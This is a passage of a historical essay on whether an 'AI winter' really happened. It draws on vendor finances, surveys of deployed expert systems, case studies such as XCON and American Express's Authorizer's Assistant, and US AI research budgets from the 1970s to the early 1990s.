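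The larger manufacturers could afford to lose money on Lisp machines for a while. Tech Monitor reported that Texas Instruments' industrial automation and AI activities lost money in 1987, partly because a major customer, presumably LMI, had gone bankrupt. Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machine in 1991. Xerox moved its AI business into a new company, Envos, in 1988 and closed it the following year.

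### The four leading software firms

The best-known sellers of shells were IntelliCorp, Teknowledge, Inference and Carnegie Group, which people in the industry called the "Gang of Four". By Phillips's figures, they had raised a total of about $72 million by 1986. All four were losing money and cutting staff in 1987–88, as Johnson and colleagues reported at the time, but their later histories were quite different.

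IntelliCorp went public in December 1983, just as it introduced its main product, a shell called KEE that cost about $60,000 a copy. Two years later it had still never posted a profit, but investors bought another $22.7 million of its shares. It recovered from the slump well enough to earn nearly $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989, its last profitable year.

In 1990 IntelliCorp bought a newer tool, Kappa, and began to play down KEE. Phillips writes that this confused customers, who stopped buying. In August 1991 the software company KnowledgeWare agreed to buy IntelliCorp for $34 million, but the deal fell through when KnowledgeWare reported an unexpected loss. IntelliCorp's final decline began after Paul Harmon had announced the end of the AI winter, and the change of product seems to have triggered it.

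Teknowledge fared worst during the slump. Half of its sales in the second half of 1985 came from services, and only a quarter from software. In 1988 it lost $10 million on $14 million of revenue. Around the end of that year it merged with American Cimflex, which made factory computer systems and also had financial problems. The combined company did not become profitable until the end of 1994.

Carnegie Group, by contrast, made no profit in any year of the boom and had its best run in the middle of the supposed winter. DEC, Ford, Boeing, Texas Instruments and US West all bought shares in it, and most of its income came from building systems for them. A new chief executive with a background in selling software arrived in 1987, and by 1992 the company had made a profit in eight quarters and had 175 employees.

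Relying on a few big customers was still dangerous. In 1992 Carnegie Group lost its defence business, which had provided 40 percent of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff. A telecommunications customer that accounted for another 30 percent left in 1996. The British firm Logica bought the company for $35 million in 1998. Carnegie Group had raised about $26 million from the share sales for which Phillips gives a value, and US West had also paid an undisclosed amount. Its investors as a group may have got their money back, but they had waited more than a decade for some of it.

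Inference had weaker ties to the leading AI laboratories than the other three. This made it harder to win work from DARPA, so it looked for commercial customers early. Phillips thinks this early search helped it when defence money ran short. From 1988 to 1990 its consultants brought in most of its revenue and all of its profit. In 1990 they began experimenting with a technique that solves a new case by comparing it with old ones. The experiments led to a program for customer-service call centres, which sold well, and the part of Inference that owned it went public in 1995. Venture investors had put in about $30 million, over at least eight rounds.

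### The mainframe vendors

While the four were in trouble, two other companies did well selling shells for mainframes, the large central computers that handled payrolls, insurance policies and bank accounts. Larry Harris, a former Dartmouth professor, had founded the older of the two, Artificial Intelligence Corporation (AICorp), in 1975. Its first product, Intellect, let people question a company database in ordinary English. AICorp charged around $50,000 for it and had sold more than 200 copies by 1984. In 1985 the company made a profit on revenue of $4.5 million.

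AICorp released a shell called KBMS in the summer of 1988, during the worst of the slump. Four large organisations, including the insurer Liberty Mutual and the chemical company DuPont, had funded and advised on its development. As a result, KBMS fitted the IBM systems that such customers already had and could use their data directly. In June 1990 AICorp raised $21.4 million from a share offering that valued the company at $80 million, more than twice what KnowledgeWare agreed to pay for IntelliCorp a year later.

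Aion sold a competing mainframe tool for more expert developers. Harmon estimated that American revenue in both firms' part of the market doubled in 1989. The two firms are some of the best company evidence for the continuity claim, because they openly sold recognisable expert-system technology at high prices just after the slump.

Their success was fairly brief. AICorp and Aion merged in 1992 to form Trinzic, which moved towards software for storing and analysing company data and became part of Platinum Technology in 1995. The Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* reported a collapse in mainframe business, so we can't assume that the rapid growth of mainframe tools in 1989 continued until 1993.

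### Losses across the industry

The Commerce Department's officials also added up vendors' profits and losses. The firms that answered their survey lost about $11 million on revenue of just over $224 million in 1989–92, or 5 cents per dollar. As a group they were profitable only in 1990. The officials then examined the accounts of four major listed vendors that were not in the survey. They lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million in 1988–93, or 22 cents per dollar.

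Part of this difference comes from the dates, since the figures for the listed companies include 1988, a terrible year. Listed companies were also more likely to have spent heavily expecting growth that didn't come, while small private firms had less money to lose. Lucid, which sold versions of the Lisp language for ordinary workstations, took $15 million from venture investors and never earned more than $5 million a year. Phillips suggests it might have survived as a small private company with $1.5 million in revenue, but its investors needed it to become much bigger.

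Histories of the AI industry are mostly about companies like Lucid and Symbolics, which had famous founders and a lot of press coverage. Phillips chose this industry partly because it had so many failures to learn from. These histories would be unlikely to mention a consultancy with eight employees and a modest profit. On the other hand, the Commerce Department's survey missed companies that had already closed, so it probably makes the industry look healthier than it was.

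The two sets of figures seem to cover most of the industry. If the four listed vendors earned their revenue evenly over the six years, they took in about $315 million in 1989–92. Adding the survey respondents' revenue brings the total to about $540 million, close to the earlier estimate of about $575 million for all vendors, though some of the listed companies' revenue may have come from other products. The losses therefore can't have been limited to a few badly run companies in an otherwise profitable business.

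### How total sales grew while the leaders failed

A company that wanted to build an expert system in the mid-1980s might buy a copy of KEE for $60,000 and a Lisp machine to run it on. Symbolics' prices for these machines fell from about $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, so the machine could easily cost more than the software. A few years later, the same company could use a general-purpose workstation or a personal computer and buy Nexpert Object, a shell from Neuron Data, for $5,000. It would still be doing AI, but AI vendors would receive $5,000 from it instead of $100,000 or more.

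Hardware makers suffered first. A specialised computer can sell at a high price only while it does something much better than ordinary computers. Lisp machines ran Lisp better, but makers of general-purpose chips had far more customers and research money, so they kept catching up. Many buyers found a Sun workstation good enough. Phillips reports that programmers remained much more productive on a Symbolics machine, but that it cost twice as much as a Sun.

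The move from Lisp to C removed another reason to buy a Lisp machine. C was a common programming language that ran on almost every computer, whereas few corporate programmers knew Lisp, and those who did were expensive. Companies needed such programmers because an expert system usually had to be connected to their existing databases. At the Computer History Museum meeting in 2018, Edward Feigenbaum, a co-founder of IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, recalled trying to sell IntelliCorp's software to Shell's computing department. The department's manager had already struggled to get another new piece of software approved and thought adding Lisp was a crazy idea.

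Teknowledge announced its switch to C at the end of 1985, and others followed. Tech Monitor blamed this "sudden rush" for Symbolics' troubles. Switching was also expensive for the software vendors, who had to rewrite their products while still supporting the old ones. It did not guarantee success, as Teknowledge's results show. Neuron Data, which had used C from the start, did much better and eventually had more than 10,000 licensees.

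Software for ordinary computers had more competitors, including some that were nearly free. NASA was Inference's first customer, but Inference's shell, ART, ran on a Lisp machine and NASA needed a version for personal computers. So NASA wrote its own imitation, CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply to industry. At the bottom of the market, VP-Expert took customers from Teknowledge. Prices fell for specialised products too. Palladian, which sold business-advice software, charged $136,000 for its Operations Advisor in 1987. Carnegie Group bought the product that year for $30,000, moved it to the personal computer and sold copies for $4,000.

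Commerce Department officials thought the market was "perhaps overpopulated" because starting an AI company cost so little. A hypothetical example shows how crowding could produce both growth and losses. Suppose five vendors each sell $20 million of software a year and spend $18 million. The market is worth $100 million, and every vendor is profitable. Five years later, twenty vendors each sell $10 million and spend $10.5 million. The market has doubled to $200 million, but the original five have lost half their sales, and every company is losing 5 cents per dollar of sales, as the surveyed firms did.

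Finally, many customers wanted a program that would solve a particular problem, not a shell. Most of the work of building one began after they had bought the shell, when somebody had to supply the rules and connect the system to the company's data. Vendors often ended up doing this themselves as consultants. The work brought in revenue, but a consulting business has to hire more people to earn more. Venture investors had paid for a software business, which can sell another copy at almost no cost.

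Phillips concludes that vendors should have sold finished applications. This is plausible, given what happened to Gensym and to Inference's call-centre software, but companies that tried it in the 1980s also failed. Applied Expert Systems sold a financial-planning program that required a Xerox Lisp machine. The company's revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million "in a day" when changes in tax law led its main customer, the insurer Travelers, to abandon the business that the program served. Palladian, which had raised more than $20 million to sell finished applications, closed in 1989.

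### Bad management or missing skills?

Phillips mostly blames the sellers, because many founders came from universities and were more interested in technology than in customers' problems. They misjudged how much help buyers would need, stayed with Lisp too long and encouraged press coverage that no product could live up to. Several of these founders agree that they had poor managers. Feigenbaum said at the Computer History Museum meeting that AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract the best executives, and IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. Peter Friedland, another of its founders, thought that any of the companies would still be around if it had found someone like Larry Ellison, who built up the database company Oracle.

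Haigh puts more weight on the customers, most of whom could not develop the skills to use expert systems well. Haigh also notes in Communications of the ACM that a shortage of specialists had driven up wages. At the 2018 meeting, Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, said that customers usually began by turning off ART's most powerful features because they did not understand them. Denny Brown of Teknowledge, also at the meeting, recalled successful projects but said that they needed people with master's degrees in AI from Stanford.

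These explanations overlap a good deal. Selling a tool to people who can't use it, for example, can be described as bad management or as a lack of skills. The explanations differ over whether better-run companies could have built a large industry. Haigh's comparison with relational databases, which store information in linked tables, is useful here. They too began as an ambitious idea that many people doubted, and the startups that sold them also had academic connections. So academic founders cannot be the main reason only one of the two industries thrived.

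Haigh said at the meeting that relational databases would have made somebody a billionaire even without Ellison, and recalled that the chief executive of Informix, a competitor, went to prison. It is hard to believe that dozens of expert-system vendors were all run so badly that they missed an opportunity of that size. Harmon added that the sellers of PC and mainframe tools were not academics, yet their sales faded too. Weak demand may also have been partly responsible for weak management, since, as Brad Allen of Inference observed, a company can hire better executives once it has shown that there is money to be made.

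Friedland raised a problem with the skills explanation. Products from Oracle and the business-software company SAP were also very hard to install, and large customers spent several times the price of the software on consultants because they expected the result to be worth it. Scarce skills can explain why expert systems were expensive, but not why companies paid for database specialists and refused to pay for expert-system specialists.

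Part of the answer may be that database skills were easier to reuse. Relational databases came to share a standard language, SQL, so a programmer who had learned it could work on payroll at one company and stock control at another. An expert system's rules for finding a worn seal in a pump were no help in approving a loan, so each new system needed a new round of interviews, and then people to keep its rules up to date. Brown thought the lack of a standard had held expert systems back. Brian McCune, who had built systems for the military, replied that standards come after success, and that databases had succeeded because they replaced something every company already had.

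DEC could justify the cost of maintaining XCON, which Feigenbaum put at $2.7 million a year in 1987, because the system saved more than twice that even on the lower estimate. A company whose expert system saved $300,000 a year could not have kept a similar maintenance team, however well the vendor was managed. With the size of the benefits added, Haigh's explanation accounts better than Phillips's for why no expert-system company became as successful as Oracle. Phillips's is more useful for explaining why Symbolics was still paying for empty offices, or why Carnegie Group recovered under a new chief executive while Teknowledge did not.

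Vendors' accounts are a poor guide to how much their customers benefited. McCune said that he had built a signal-analysis system for $1 million, and that a senior official told him five years later that it had saved $500 million. The $500 million figure comes from an official's remark, remembered long afterwards, and may be far too high. But even if the system had saved only $10 million, the vendor's accounts would have shown a $1 million sale, the same as if the customer had stopped using it after a month.

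## Surveys and case reports: whether organisations kept using the systems

Vendors' accounts cover only sales, so evidence that people kept using AI has to come from customers. This evidence is scarcer than evidence of sales, and nobody seems to have counted working systems year by year. The surviving sources are a few surveys, a follow-up of early expert systems, and many articles by companies about systems they were proud of.

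This evidence mixes the number of new systems, the total in use and the money they save, which can move in different directions. Companies might introduce fewer new systems each year while the total in use still rises, because most of the old ones are still running. The total might also fall with little financial loss, if a few large systems produce most of the savings and stay in use.

### What the surveys counted as use

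In the spring of 1988, during the vendors' worst year, Ovum contacted 29 banks in the United States and Europe and found operational expert systems in 19 of them, according to Johnson and colleagues. Ovum studied 12 in more depth, and at least seven of these had started within the previous year.

Ovum was stricter than most about what it counted. As recently as mid-1987, it had found few working systems in finance, and those that people called operational had often turned out to be trials. But it chose banks at the leading edge of the technology, so the figure of 19 out of 29 does not represent banks in general.

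Customers were putting expert systems to work just as the vendors were laying people off, which seems to count against the standard account. But large systems took a long time to build, so the number of working systems could have risen in 1988 even if companies had stopped starting new projects. American Express needed 18 months for one that it finished in 1991. A bank whose system started work in early 1988 may well have chosen its tools in 1986, at the height of the boom.

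D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed business users for the Alvey Directorate, which ran the British government's computing research programme. They found that working projects were "relatively simple in form and scope". They also agreed with Ovum that American workstation software had made very little impact on British businesses, which mostly used British shells for personal computers. If they were right, the collapse of the Lisp machine market can't have had much direct effect on British users.

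The largest count comes from *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, a literature review published in the journal Interfaces in 1996, which found records of 440 expert systems in use. It counted only systems with a published description saying they were operational, which leaves out nearly everything small or secret. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) mentions another study with a sample of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont alone, most of them very small and built by one person. DuPont can hardly have had almost a third as many systems as the rest of the business world, so the true total must have been far above 440.

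The Interfaces review also found that 97 percent of the papers had appeared since 1986. This does not prove that use grew through the winter, because the percentage would be the same if most of the papers had come out in 1988–90 and then tailed off. Because publication takes time, a paper from 1989 may describe a system that a company built in 1986, which makes the first winter years look busier than they were. The delay also means that a review that stops in 1993 will have missed many systems from 1992 and 1993.

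The Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* gives the highest estimate, that 70–80 percent of the Fortune 500, or 350 to 400 companies, used AI "to varying degrees". Under that wording, a company where one engineer ran a $249 expert-system shell on a personal computer would count the same as one that ran its factories with AI. The department also included neural networks and fuzzy logic, so a company could be counted without ever having had an expert system.

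There is no matching estimate for 1987, so we can't tell whether use rose or fell. But if the figure is even roughly right, large American companies had not given up on AI by the end of the supposed winter.

### Fewer papers about new systems

The Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence conference began in 1989 and at first accepted only papers about deployed systems. Senator (2026) counted these papers in *Implications for AI Research*, and also counted how many had "expert" or "knowledge" in their titles.

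| Year | Papers on deployed systems | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The series ends there because the conference began to accept emerging applications in 1997.

The number of papers fell by nearly half in four years and then stayed about level. This could mean that organisations were installing fewer new systems, but there are other possible explanations. The first conference could draw on systems built over several years before it existed, while later ones had to rely more on recent work. The organisers also wanted innovative applications, so the tenth bank to install a program for screening credit-card charges would have had little to report, even though it added as much to the number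 of systems in use as the first.

Each system also tends to appear only once, in the year its builders write it up, though it may then run for a decade. The eight conferences accepted 159 papers. If all the systems they described had kept running, the number in use would have risen every year while the number of papers fell.

The counts are mild evidence against the most optimistic version of the continuity claim. If companies had been finding more and more new uses for AI in the early 1990s, a conference devoted to such uses would probably have grown, or at least held steady. But the number of papers also depended on how many the organisers had room for and how strict they were.

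### Two-thirds of the early systems disappeared

Success stories are usually written when a system is new, so finding out how long it lasted takes a follow-up. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) traced an important subset of the commercial applications in a 1987 catalogue by telephone and found out what had happened to each. Companies had stopped using most of them by 1992, though about a third were still thriving.

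Gill's study is the best evidence for a winter in operational use because it followed the same systems over time. Its survival rate may be too high, since systems whose owners had vanished would have been harder to find. But some systems in the catalogue may never have been in regular use, given what Ovum found in 1987.

If companies abandoned the systems at a steady rate, they stopped using about 20 percent of the remaining ones each year. The effect on total use depends on how many new systems replaced them. The table starts with an imaginary 100 systems in 1987 and applies the 20 percent annual loss to both old and new systems.

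| New systems each year, 1988–92 | Running in 1990 | Running in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 33 |
| 10 | 76 | 66 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 173 | 201 |
| 50, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 | 145 | 119 |

In the last row, companies install fewer new systems every year, and by 1992 they install only a fifth as many as in 1988. But more systems are running in 1992 than in 1987, and total use peaks in 1990, well after new installations start to fall.

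So Gill's finding is compatible with either growth or decline in total use. In banking at least, working systems were so rare in mid-1987 that companies didn't need to install many to make up for the losses. The total therefore probably rose for the first few years of the supposed winter.

The years after 1990 are harder to judge. The Commerce Department estimated that corporations developed $171 million of expert systems internally in 1993. If each system cost an average of $250,000, which is an invented figure, that would come to nearly 700 systems in a year. The average could easily be wrong by a factor of five, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with the standard account's implication that organisations had started few new systems.

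Gill's analysis suggests that most of the abandoned systems had not failed technically or economically. They were abandoned because users did not accept them, the developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the organisation's priorities shifted. The loss of developers and the trouble with maintenance fit Haigh's argument that customers lacked the skills to maintain expert systems.

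The line between managerial and economic failure isn't very sharp, though. Suppose a system saves a company $100,000 a year, and its only developer leaves. A replacement with the right training would cost $80,000 and need a year to understand the rules. The company abandons the system, and a manager explains that it could not retain its developers. The manager is right, but the system also wasn't worth enough to justify the cost of keeping it.

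Nurminen and colleagues helped develop eight systems at Nokia's research centre in 1986–90 and looked more than a decade later at what had become of them. They found that three were out of use by about 1997 and listed the other five as still in use in some form, two of them with a question mark. The eight were the centre's most influential and widely used applications, so five out of eight is probably much better than usual.

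One of the five was a tool for designing radio circuits. Engineers tried out the complete system only in a pilot, partly because its Lisp software needed an expensive workstation. Collecting design rules from experienced engineers was manageable for a prototype, but keeping the rules up to date was extremely difficult. Nokia's developers kept only the graphical interface, which they rewrote for Windows. Nokia's project planner could schedule tasks automatically, but its users mostly preferred to move them by hand. A survey of whether the programs were still running would have counted both as successes, although little of the original AI was in use.

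Conversely, a survey of abandoned systems can make a useful one look like a failure. Nokia used another system, DXCON, to configure several hundred deliveries of telephone-exchange equipment, and stopped using it when the fixed-exchange business declined and the company no longer needed the work that the program did.

Nurminen and colleagues also point out that published descriptions usually cover prototypes or systems that have been in use for only a short time. The 440 systems in the Interfaces review were presumably working when they were written about. If they fell out of use nearly as quickly as the systems Gill studied, many had already stopped by 1993.

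### What XCON saved and what it cost

A count of systems is a poor measure of their value because it gives the same weight to a spreadsheet-sized program at DuPont as to XCON. Dollar figures would be better, but Ovum found that companies rarely gave them. The Californian bank Security Pacific was an exception, reporting that its new system for detecting debit-card fraud had saved $144,000 in potential losses over one weekend. The bank is unlikely to have chosen a quiet weekend to report, so extrapolating from it to a full year of weekends, which gives about $7.5 million, may produce too high a figure.

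Senator suggests that even a good expert system might have saved little because it often handled only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up a small part of a doctor's time. Halving the time spent on a task that makes up a tenth of the working day saves 5 percent of the day.

XCON did not have this problem, because configuring orders was a large, repetitive job at DEC. The company had already tried and failed to write an ordinary program for it. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98 percent accuracy, and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. That estimate falls between the two already mentioned, which were $40 million over six years and more than $40 million a year when a related system was included.

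If the 80,000 orders came in over about six years, the lowest of these estimates works out at $500 an order, the middle one at about $1,900 and the highest at $3,000. A VAX could cost well over $100,000, so none of these figures is absurd, and the arithmetic doesn't help much in choosing between them.

XCON's saving is the difference between what DEC spent and what it would have spent without the system, which nobody could observe. XCON probably saved a great deal compared with having technicians check every order by hand. It would have saved less compared with simplifying the product range, or with a second, more successful attempt at writing an ordinary program. Anyone estimating the saving had to choose a comparison, and estimators who worked on XCON had an incentive to choose one that made the saving look large.

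The costs are easier to believe, because DEC had to pay them. In 1989, 59 staff maintained its expert systems. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, including overheads, they cost $5.9 million a year. The lowest estimate of XCON's savings, about $6.7 million a year, would barely have covered that, though the staff also maintained DEC's other expert systems. If the savings were $40 million a year, DEC got back almost seven dollars for each dollar it spent on these staff.

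DEC employed 59 people for this work two years after the Lisp machine market collapsed, which is good evidence that it was still using the systems. Even if DEC exaggerated its savings to journalists or conference audiences, it is unlikely to have kept paying dozens of specialists to maintain programs that nobody ran.

### The Authorizer's Assistant

The Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system at American Express, is the clearest case of a system that outlasted the industry that built it. An ordinary transaction system decides most requests from shops to charge a customer's card and refers the doubtful ones to the Assistant. The Assistant settles some of these automatically and sends the rest to a human authorizer, with supporting information and a recommendation.

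According to *AI at AmEx*, a column Harvey Newquist wrote for Dr. Dobb's soon after the summer of 1992, American Express made its first attempt in 1984 with K:Base, a Lisp program for handling foreign-exchange rates. The project was too broad, and the company abandoned it amid internal politics and complaints that the vendor had promised too much. When American Express, one of AI's most committed customers, later set up a fund for risky technology projects, it expected about half of them to fail.

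Newquist wrote that the Authorizer's Assistant did the work of 700 authorizers and that estimates of its savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. The two figures may not be independent, because somebody could have estimated the savings by multiplying 700 by the annual cost of an authorizer. If that cost was $30,000, the result would be $21 million. This calculation would leave out the cost of building and running the system.

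American Express built a second system, the Credit Assistant, during the supposed winter. It helped analysts review accounts that showed signs of fraud or might not be paid. Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson (1992) report in *The Credit Assistant* that analysts had needed an average of 22 computer transactions to resolve a case, and that the new system gathered the same information in one. It also kept track of state laws, because a debt collection method that was legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine. The first operating centre began using it in August 1991, and all the American centres had it by December.

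Nine people worked on the Credit Assistant for 18 months, which is 13.5 years of work if all of them were full-time. At an assumed $100,000 per person per year, the labour cost about $1.35 million, not counting outside contractors, software or computers. Newquist reports that the company itself estimated savings of at least $1.4 million a year, which would cover the labour cost in about a year.

Dzierzanowski and colleagues, two of whom worked at American Express, also say that the company had seen the first system as risky but now saw these systems as a stable technology. Its ordinary software group took over maintenance of the Credit Assistant, and a third system, for new accounts, was due in November 1992. This is what we would expect if the continuity claim were true, and it happened while Symbolics, whose machines had originally run the Authorizer's Assistant, was heading for bankruptcy.

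By the end of the 1990s the system had dropped out of the news. Hernandez (2001), in *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, asked both the vendor and the customer what had become of it. Richard Barfus ran MindBox, which had grown out of the original vendor, Inference. He said the system had been in production for 13 years and only five people maintained it, where a comparable system might need 30 or 40.

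Barfus was selling this kind of software, but Marilyn Stark, the American Express director in charge of the system, confirmed the main point. It had run day and night since late 1988 and still used the original rules, and it had moved from a Symbolics machine to an IBM workstation. The core application contained more than 3,000 rules, and the whole system about 35,000. (Dzierzanowski and colleagues date its nationwide use to November 1989, a year later, but on either date it had lasted more than a decade.)

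Barfus attributed the silence to customers, who refused to publicise successful systems because they did not want competitors to copy them. Stark said that the industry had moved on to newer things, such as neural networks. In either case, a survey of publications would miss systems that were still working, and secrecy would be most likely to hide the most valuable ones. But a company has just as much reason to keep quiet about an expensive failure, so published articles can't show how many of the unreported systems were still running and how many had been abandoned.

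Lemonodor's *Authorization Assistance* (April 2003) quoted Jack Gray, who had worked on the system since the mid-1980s. Management had asked the staff to reassess the whole system, and Gray expected pressure to rewrite it in a language other than Lisp. So it was still running more than 14 years after it started, but its future was uncertain.

### DART and the thirty years of research

The most spectacular claim about the value of AI in this period, and one often repeated, is that a military program called DART saved enough to pay back everything DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, scheduled the movement of American troops and supplies from Europe to Saudi Arabia during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91.

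The 1994 Commerce assessment includes this claim, but only in the form that DART "reportedly" more than offset DARPA's investment in AI. It doesn't name who did the calculation or give an amount for either the savings or the research. Planning researchers later cited the assessment for a larger claim, that DART had paid back all of the US government's investment in AI over 30 years, but added no evidence for it.

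The Defense Department was spending about $125 million a year on AI research by the early 1990s, so DARPA's spending over three decades probably came to at least several hundred million dollars. A scheduling program might conceivably save that much in a war if it allowed the military to charter far fewer ships or finish the deployment weeks earlier. Knowing whether DART did would require an estimate of how well the planners would have managed with their older methods. The claim that DART had repaid 30 years of AI research also suited the Commerce officials, who were arguing that the government should keep paying for such research.

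DART was probably useful, but it is much less likely that anyone measured its value to within a few hundred million dollars. Commerce's report on AALPS, a program for planning how to load military aircraft, is more modest and easier to believe. The program had to keep each aircraft's centre of gravity in the right place, given the shape and weight of every piece of cargo. It cut the time needed to produce or change a load plan from about a week to about an hour, and the people who loaded the aircraft could check that difference themselves.

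## Research budgets, memberships and conferences: how far the academic record differs

The story that DART repaid 30 years of DARPA's AI research depends on knowing what that research cost. Budget figures are easier to find than counts of working systems, but those for 1987 range from $47 million to $257 million, depending on whose spending they cover and which work they include as AI.

The standard account should be strongest on research funding. This funding also bears on the vendors' losses, because defence money paid for some of the AI tools they sold. If that money disappeared first, the commercial slump might have been a side effect of decisions in Washington.

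### What the laboratories lost in the 1970s

Haigh's case against a first winter begins with the Lighthill report of 1973. He argues in Communications of the ACM that its purpose was to justify cutting off Michie's Edinburgh laboratory, the most important AI centre in Britain. If so, the research council had already made its decision, and the report is poor evidence that the state of the research had turned funders against AI. But Haigh gives no figures for British spending before or after the report, and without them we can't tell whether the cuts were as severe as people say.

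The US Congress began restricting military research before Lighthill's report appeared. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) traces the change to Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment to the defence legislation for 1970, which aimed to stop the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military use. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

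Accounts differ on whether Lighthill's report had any influence in America. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives it some credit for moving DARPA's money out of robotics, but also quotes Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, as saying that "it didn't affect this country".

DARPA became a more difficult sponsor after George Heilmeier took over as director in 1975. He demanded concrete products and deadlines, and complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". According to Roland and Shiman, the computing office spent about 60 percent of its money on basic research and 40 percent on applied research at the start of the decade. Under Heilmeier these shares roughly reversed. The office's total budget stayed flat from 1975 to 1977 while consumer prices rose by about 13 percent, which cut its purchasing power by roughly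 a tenth.

A later DARPA director told Congress that the agency's total funding, adjusted for inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976. In 1979 it was still below its 1970 level. The decline began four years before the first winter supposedly did, and it covered everything DARPA funded, not just AI.

Wikipedia's example of the American cuts is that DARPA cancelled $3 million a year of speech research at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. This seems to be partly wrong. According to the National Research Council, DARPA committed $3 million a year in 1971 to a five-year programme, which Carnegie Mellon shared with four other main groups and some smaller contractors. The programme ran for its full five years, but DARPA then refused to fund a planned second five years, amid an argument over how the researchers had tested their systems. Losing the second programme must have hurt, but it is different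 from having a grant cancelled halfway through.

According to the same history, DARPA's AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", though researchers had to write more reports and show more results. This complicates Haigh's view that the famous laboratories bore the cuts. Perhaps some of the memoirists remembered a loss of independence as a loss of money. The Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robotics, did lose funding. But Heilmeier promoted the development of Lisp machines, so part of DARPA's spending in the supposed winter went towards the product that Symbolics later sold.

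### Three thousand members and a thousand travellers

Haigh's main evidence that the field kept growing is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew about 23 percent a year in the five years after the Lighthill report, compared with 19 percent a year in the four years before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

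Membership measures interest, though, and people can be interested in a subject without being paid to study it. A programmer at an insurance company who wanted to read about AI counted as much as the head of a laboratory. The nearly 1,000 registrations for the 1977 international AI conference are somewhat better evidence of spending, because somebody had to pay for most of those people to travel.

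The ACM may also be the wrong comparison. Haigh's later column reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, a sixfold increase. SIGART grew between five- and sixfold from 1969 to 1978. By this measure, AI kept pace with computer science as a university subject, which is less impressive than outgrowing the ACM but far from a collapse.

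Haigh seems to be right that AI as a whole had no winter in the 1970s. But that claim would be too strong for DARPA-funded research, where a long squeeze on funding and a change of rules made life harder for the people who depended on the agency. Both can be true because the field was spreading to universities that had never had a large DARPA contract to lose.

### Strategic Computing grew until 1988

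The budget record for the 1980s is much better. The first two rows of this table come from the National Research Council and cover AI research funded by all federal agencies. The third row gives Roland and Shiman's figures for the Strategic Computing Initiative's budget.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research, without Strategic Computing | $57m | $94m | $136m | $165m | $159m |
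| Federal AI research, with Strategic Computing | $106m | $157m | $252m | $257m | $274m |
| Strategic Computing budget | not given | $68m | $116m | $102m | $132m |

Federal funding more than doubled in four years by either definition. Strategic Computing never reached the $150 million a year its planners wanted, but its budget peaked in 1988, in the middle of the AI vendors' slump.

Strategic Computing had already been through one budget crisis. The administration asked for $142 million for 1986, but Congress cut military research and passed a law requiring automatic reductions in the federal deficit. President Reagan exempted missile defence and military personnel, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb their share. The programme received $116 million, including $12 million that Congress had reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University. Its budget for designing parallel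 computers, which split a problem among many processors, fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. Funding for AI research fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and recovered by the next year, so disappointment with AI can't have been the main reason for these cuts.

It was a major reason for the next round. Jack Schwartz, the computing office's new director, thought AI was possible but needed new ideas that money could not buy. He compared the existing approach to trying to row to the moon, where more galley slaves would not help. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy, two of the most eminent people in the field, led a half-hour presentation on their groups' progress in speech recognition, language and navigation. Schwartz told them he saw no improvement at all.

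The office's combined budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, a cut of about 40 percent after inflation. Schwartz reduced funding for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990 and stopped the autonomous land vehicle, but he increased funding for speech recognition and started work on neural models and machine learning. Robert Simpson, who managed some of the AI programmes, lobbied against the cuts with a list of more than 80 AI systems that were operational or in prototype, and said the price of one bomber would pay for a decade of AI research. Craig Fields, who had become DARPA's director, restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

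Researchers with DARPA contracts did go through a severe winter, but its worst part lasted two or three years. Strategic Computing shrank to less than $100 million by 1990 and had disappeared from DARPA's budget by 1993. Its computer-design work had moved into a new programme for high-performance computing.

### A deep cut and a steady total

The Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* describes the following years very differently. Department officials estimated that total American spending on AI research had stayed just above $200 million a year since 1990. The federal government paid about 75 percent of this, or $150 million a year, mostly through the Defense Department.

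Whether federal spending on AI research collapsed depends almost entirely on whether Strategic Computing counts as AI. If it does, spending fell by about half after inflation, from $274 million in 1988 to $150 million a year in the early 1990s. If it doesn't, the 1988 figure is $159 million and the fall was less than a fifth.

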